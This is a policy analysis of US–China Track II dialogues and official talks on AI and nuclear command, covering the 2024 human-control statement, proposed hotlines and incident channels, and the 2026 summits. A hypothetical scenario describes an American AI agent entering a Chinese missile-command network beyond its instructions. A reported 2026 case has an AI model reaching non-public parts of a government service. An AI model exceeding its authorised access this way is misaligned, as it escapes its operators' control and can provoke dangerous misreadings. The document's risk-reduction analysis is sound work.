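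Records from both governments could show whether the dialogue influenced the statement. The most useful would be the memo in which Chinese officials recommended the sentence to Xi. If it cited a CISS report or a discussion with the Americans, that would be strong evidence of Track II's influence. The White House's drafts would show who proposed the sentence, when, and whether they had adapted it from the 2022 paper. Dated minutes from the dialogue would show when the Chinese experts first accepted the principle and whether they had official permission to do so. If they had permission, the dialogue may have revealed a change in Beijing's position without causing it.

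### What the statement covers and leaves out

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 paper covered more of what happens before and after that decision. The table compares the wording of the two texts.

| Stage | 2022 paper | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and software warn of an attack | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered |
| Software advises the leader | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered |
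| The leader decides | Covered | Covered |
| Crews receive and carry out the order | Covered if critical | Not covered |
| A rival uses AI to attack the command network | Not covered | Not covered |

The United States, then, promised less in the Lima statement than it had already promised. China's participation was new. The wider wording had proved hard to keep even among friendly governments. Shanahan notes that it appeared in the original draft of an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

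The statement does not cover most of the ways AI could make nuclear use more likely, because they would lead a human to make the wrong decision. Shanahan stresses that the danger extends well beyond nuclear systems. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other systems feed information into them. A language model that helps write a routine intelligence assessment could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing AI was involved. Shanahan wants American leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

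The two governments also did not define "human control". The American glossary's entry for "meaningful human control", which covers weapons in general, requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether an action is lawful, and use properly tested weapons. A president who approved a launch after reading one line of software-generated advice might fail this test and still satisfy the Lima statement. Sun similarly argues that in many systems that nominally have a human in the loop, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

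Neither government has a way to check that the other is keeping its word. Kahl explains that this would be difficult even if both were willing, because an outsider cannot easily tell military AI software from civilian software, or a satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Inspectors who could look closely enough to find out might also learn how to attack the system.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the statement is not a formal agreement. It is still a useful standard. If a Chinese or American official proposed automating a launch decision, opponents within the same government could cite their own president's public rejection of the idea. Officials can also build on the statement. Kahl would add a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command, and Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang made further proposals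 in September 2026.

Sun thinks banning AI from nuclear command altogether would be unrealistic, and suggests breaking the process into steps and looking for acceptable limits at each one. This would address the statement's main weakness, but it would require both governments to describe systems they now keep secret.

### Why Beijing agreed while its nuclear policy was closing

The most persuasive explanation is that the promise required almost nothing of Xi. China did not have to give up weapons, disclose their number or admit inspectors. The promise also suits a leader who wants to keep personal control of nuclear weapons. By contrast, the risk-reduction measures that Washington proposed in November 2023 would have required both countries to change their behaviour, and China left them unanswered for months. They included notification of missile launches, a crisis hotline and ways to avoid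 dangerous encounters in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

Xi's own interests probably changed more after Woodside than the views of Chinese experts did. The promise would have required equally little of China at Woodside, so its low demands do not explain the timing. By November 2024 Trump had won the presidential election, and both governments said they wanted a smooth transition. A modest agreement with Biden helped show that the relationship was stable. Because Xi controls nuclear policy so tightly, officials could move quickly once he wanted an agreement.

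The focus on AI also let Beijing agree to something about nuclear weapons without resuming the nuclear talks it had suspended in July 2024. Resuming them would have looked like a retreat. Both governments put the sentence on nuclear weapons next to their remarks on AI, where they were still cooperating; they had sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations that year. The Chinese experts could also speak more freely about AI than about their country's arsenal.

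The last explanation is that Beijing trusted the people involved. Fu had been a senior diplomat, and CISS does commissioned work for China's science and finance ministries. These connections probably helped the dialogue survive the pandemic and a change of American president, and gave its reports a better chance of reaching officials. But the Chinese partners in the old nuclear series had close ties to the military and the foreign ministry, and party leaders still rejected their experts' advice to begin official talks.

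## Confidence-building measures: what was proposed and what governments adopted

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in more than two years and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Experts from the Track II dialogues had also asked for rules for AI cyberattacks on nuclear command, a shared definition of human control and a hotline between the two militaries, but the governments have announced none of these.

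### What Washington and Moscow did

The American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It carried written messages so that each side had time to read carefully before answering. Lonergan (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, recounts that Washington used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from miscalculating.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that followed each other at close range. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations and not to aim weapons at passing ships in mock attacks, and their officers met every year to go over what had gone wrong. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

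Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Lonergan still finds the measures useful, partly because when a rival suddenly departs from an agreed routine, the other side gets early warning of trouble.

Lonergan thinks confidence-building measures suit AI better than arms control does. AI has both civilian and military uses, so cheating on a limit would be hard to detect, and neither government wants to disclose what its systems can do. Both are also reluctant to accept limits because nobody knows how large AI's military advantages will be. Confidence-building measures require less of governments, but AI complicates them too. American and Soviet captains in 1972 could both see that their ships had nearly collided, but a country that finds an intruder in its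 network may not know who sent it, whether it was an AI agent, or whether it was doing what its operators wanted.

### What the experts proposed

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, who take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes the proposals.

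Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems (NC3) or its most important infrastructure. Each military would have to require an officer to approve any such attack, and build its AI agents to stop and ask when they encountered such a target. The rule would still allow officers to approve these attacks. It is meant for cases where an agent malfunctions or exceeds its instructions and the victim cannot tell that nobody ordered the attack.

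Neither side could easily check that the other was following the rule, and an AI agent that failed to recognise a network as part of NC3 would not seek human approval before attacking it. The rule could also make an accident look deliberate. If both governments had declared that only humans order such attacks, a country that found an AI tool in its nuclear network would have more reason to think a human had sent it. Sisson's rule therefore needs to be paired with a way to report accidents.

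A 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi is a discouraging precedent. They promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Intent would matter just as much in a dispute over a stray AI agent.

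The idea of protecting nuclear command from hackers dates back at least to 2021, when the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai institute published a joint report on the subject. A professor at the PLA's National Defense University contributed to the report, so at least one Chinese military scholar had already worked on the subject with Americans.

Jiang proposes red lines that overlap with Sisson's rule. They would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a limit Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. They would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Protecting infrastructure would probably be the hardest part to agree on, because the same power grid can supply a hospital and a naval base. A short list of forbidden targets would be easier to keep to, but each government would first have to tell the other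 which networks belonged on it.

Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise both could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy. They could do this by working through cases, such as whether an officer is in control when a program picks 50 targets and the officer has 20 seconds to approve them. A vague definition would change nothing, but one precise enough to settle such cases might rule out systems that one military already relies on. Other familiar terms can mislead too. Kimmel notes that Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", and warns that such terms can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners.

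Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The call would have to come before the other side retaliated, but two automated systems could attack each other several times before anyone called. A hotline would work better if both militaries also slowed their systems down, as Sisson's rule would require for the most dangerous targets.

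Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests extending the human-control statement to Britain, France and Russia, and taking it to the United Nations. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises this and other Chinese proposals from May 2026. Britain and France had already made a broader promise with the United States in 2022, so their signatures would add little. Russia's signature would add more, because Russia is developing a nuclear-armed drone that can reportedly operate by itself. Sun also wants more detailed rules, but a text that suited more governments would probably be no more specific than the existing one.

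Other Chinese experts focused on incident notification, in which each government would tell the other when one of its AI systems had caused, or might cause, serious harm. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents and joint exercises to rehearse them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting and early warning among suitable subjects for cooperation, but warned that China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

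The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. It is unclear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing of something like this, which involved neither China nor any military system. A low threshold would fill the channel with company mishaps, and each notice would reveal a weakness to a competitor. But officials could always avoid reporting their own accident if the threshold were high, by deciding that it fell short.

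### A small poll on what is feasible

Before Xi's visit in September, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who work on AI safety in Track II dialogues, for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They gave 12 possible topics for official AI talks two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance that such talks could make meaningful progress) and one for value in reducing serious risks.

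Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement in 2024, and the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the four leading topics were nuclear risk, the use of AI to make weapons, including biological ones, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors.

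The thirteen respondents came from one former diplomat's contacts and their referrals, so they cannot represent either community, and their ratings are opinions about what Beijing would accept. The Track II participants were more optimistic than the former officials, perhaps because they know more about current Chinese thinking, or because the former officials have seen more talks fail. The former officials were still fairly hopeful about measures on nuclear risk, which is better evidence than enthusiasm from people who already spend their time on dialogues.

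### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

The United States and China announced a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, then added a defence telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) argues that Beijing rarely uses such links in a crisis.

Their clearest example is from February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into US airspace. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the defence telephone link, which the Americans had understood was for this kind of incident. Wei refused the call, and the Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

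American officials had also struggled to reach Chinese leaders and officials in earlier crises. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. Austin and the chairman of the joint chiefs, Mark Milley, failed to reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

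Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons for China's reluctance to use hotlines in a crisis. Chinese leaders suspect that a hotline would make the Americans bolder in their military operations near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and talking early could waste those chances. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker side cannot safely be as open as the stronger one. Chinese officials below the top have little authority to speak, and those who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. They wait for the leadership to settle on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

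One call that did work was Milley's in 2020, made to assure a worried PLA that no American attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland also give Track II part of the credit for it.

These cases suggest that Beijing answers hotline calls when it is frightened and refuses them when it is angry. An AI agent in its nuclear command network could both frighten and anger it. The record may also look worse than it is, because the press reports refused calls but not routine ones. Freeman and McFarland want Washington to keep negotiating over hotlines but stop relying on them, and to add channels that Beijing is less likely to suspend. Their suggestions include low-profile meetings between designated officials, a non-political coordinator for China attached to the National Security Council, and Track II dialogues.

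### A stray AI tool, from detection to reply

In a hypothetical example, an American AI agent is mapping the computers of a Chinese air-defence network during a period of tension over Taiwan. Without being instructed to, it follows a shared connection into a second network, which also carries orders to missile brigades.

At 00:05 Chinese security software detects the agent and cuts the connection. The technicians cannot tell whether the agent was looking around or preparing to block launch orders. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual by Michael Swaine based largely on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, warns that Beijing would be extremely sensitive to any apparent threat to its nuclear deterrent. It also finds that lower-level Chinese officials tend to delay bad news for fear of punishment. The technicians have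 to report that a foreign agent got past them, so the first delay may come before any general hears of the problem.

At 00:20 the American operators see that their agent has left its assigned network, and they shut the agent down. Warning Beijing immediately would mean admitting to a secret operation and revealing part of how it worked. The intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the White House need two hours to agree on a message. Because this delay arises within the American system, a faster hotline would not shorten it.

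The message goes out to the Chinese at 02:20. It says that the agent entered the network by mistake and that its operators have stopped it. It also has to include technical details that the Chinese can check against what they found, because a real attacker would also claim the attack was an accident.

A Chinese duty officer receives the message but has no authority to answer it. If it came through a civilian channel, someone must first take it to the military. The technicians' report and the American explanation go up separately, because China's government and military make decisions through separate systems and its intelligence agencies share information poorly. Xi may hear about the intrusion hours before he hears that the Americans have called it a mistake. After the purges, the Central Military Commission could do little to help him weigh the two reports.

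By the following evening, Washington has had no reply. Meanwhile, Chinese commanders have moved some mobile launchers out of their bases to protect them, and American satellites have detected the movement. The silence and the movement could easily look like preparation for war, although both might occur because China's leaders have not yet decided what to think. Swaine advises American officials not to assume that a failure to reply is hostile, which is good advice but hard to follow on the second day of such a crisis.

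Centralisation would cause a different problem if a Chinese AI agent strayed into an American network. The Chinese operators would have to report their mistake to their superiors, and only the top leaders could decide to tell the Americans. American officials might find the agent first and call Beijing, where no one would yet have permission to explain what had happened.

Christian Ruhl, a specialist on global risks cited by Freeman and McFarland, proposes a text-based hotline as a partial solution. Officials could acknowledge a message on it without replying, so a duty officer could confirm receipt at 02:21 without committing China to anything. The Americans would know that the message had arrived, though not whether Xi believed them. Beijing would have to authorise such acknowledgements in advance, which would be much easier than deciding during a crisis. The exercises that Xiao proposes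 would be a good place to practise sending them.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aim narrowly, as keeping criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices for this. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months.

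Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round of talks in New York in September. Before they began, Chen described them in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. But China's commerce ministry placed them within the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Lonergan, the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

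The presidents endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
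| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference could matter if an official later argued that a simple targeting program's failure did not have to be reported because the program was not "super intelligence". Neither side's passage mentions nuclear weapons or the military. A separate Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, adds that "AI must be kept under human control".

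On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. This was closer to what the Track II experts had asked for than his description in May, though it was still an American agenda. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

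### Who runs them, and whether they met in November

The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in late November that both sides had confirmed the next exchange for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. As of 5 December there was no public report that it had taken place. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

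The two governments have also not said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what either side must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical failure could still be mistaken for an attack. On the talks as a whole, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

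Trade officials have some advantages as organisers of the AI talks. According to a May analysis from Fudan University, the trade teams meet relatively often and have a stable channel, and the AI talks will probably lean towards trade questions such as export controls. A vice premier is also better placed than an arms control diplomat to get a message to Xi. But trade officials do not work on nuclear command. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for AI. The people who run the trade talks could do little with a warning about an AI agent in a missile network unless they knew whom to call in the military.

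Jiang's hotline would fit more naturally in the two militaries' own channels. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month. The Chinese defence ministry's summary of the Washington meeting mentions avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but not AI.

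### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If both governments stood by this, it would cover far more than the 2024 statement on human control, which applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

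However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention military operations. In 2024 both governments published the same commitment in almost the same words, whereas the evidence for the new agreement is an American official's television interview. The agreement also does not define a "major" action or specify how much the human has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

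The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the declaration towards limiting arsenals or managing risks.

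In his own statement, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join arms control talks. This was a possible sign of movement, though he may have left the position out just for the occasion. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his, which sounds like the usual position.

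NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before the summit, listed useful outcomes, including a commitment by all three countries to human control, senior-level channels on AI and nuclear risk, fail-safe reviews in each country, better crisis communication between Washington and Beijing, and talks on giving notice of missile tests. The leaders announced none of these. NTI had also advised modest expectations, and said that a commitment to begin dialogues, with clear instructions to officials, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but published no instructions. According to The Korea Times, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

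### Proposals and results

The table compares the main proposals with what the governments had announced by 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Proposed by | Result | Link to Track II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authority over AI cyberattacks on NC3 | Sisson | Not adopted | Sisson takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |
| Red lines around NC3 and civilian infrastructure | Jiang | Not adopted, apart from the 2024 statement on nuclear use | Jiang takes part in the same dialogue |
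| Shared definition of meaningful human control | Jiang | Not adopted | Same |
| Military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Not adopted; nobody has announced a military role for the new channel | Same |
| Notification of AI incidents | Xiao, Cai, US officials | Agreed in September; no published rules | Xiao takes part in the same dialogue; no evidence that it led to the decision |
| Human-control statement by more nuclear states | Sun, NTI | Not adopted | Sun takes part in the same dialogue |
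| Human involvement in major military AI decisions | Unknown | Agreed orally, according to Bessent | None documented |
| Fail-safe reviews | NTI | Not adopted in Shenzhen | Subject of a dialogue since 2024 |
| Notice of missile tests | NTI; Washington in 2023 | Not adopted | None documented |
| Official dialogue on nuclear risks | NTI | Promised, with no date | None documented |

The incident channel is the measure that the dialogues are most likely to have influenced. Xiao had asked for something very similar four months before the governments agreed to it, and the Reuters report on Sisson's and Jiang's proposals describes the dialogue's work as helping to inform official discussions.

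But similar wording does not prove influence, because anyone who knows Cold War history is likely to think of a hotline. The American side raised the idea in talks led by the Treasury, whose officials have no known role in the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. Sisson and Jiang published their proposals only weeks before the agreement, although officials could have heard them privately much earlier. A White House official later confirmed that Washington had tried out its ideas in Track II before military contacts resumed in 2023, but no official has yet said the same about the AI channel.
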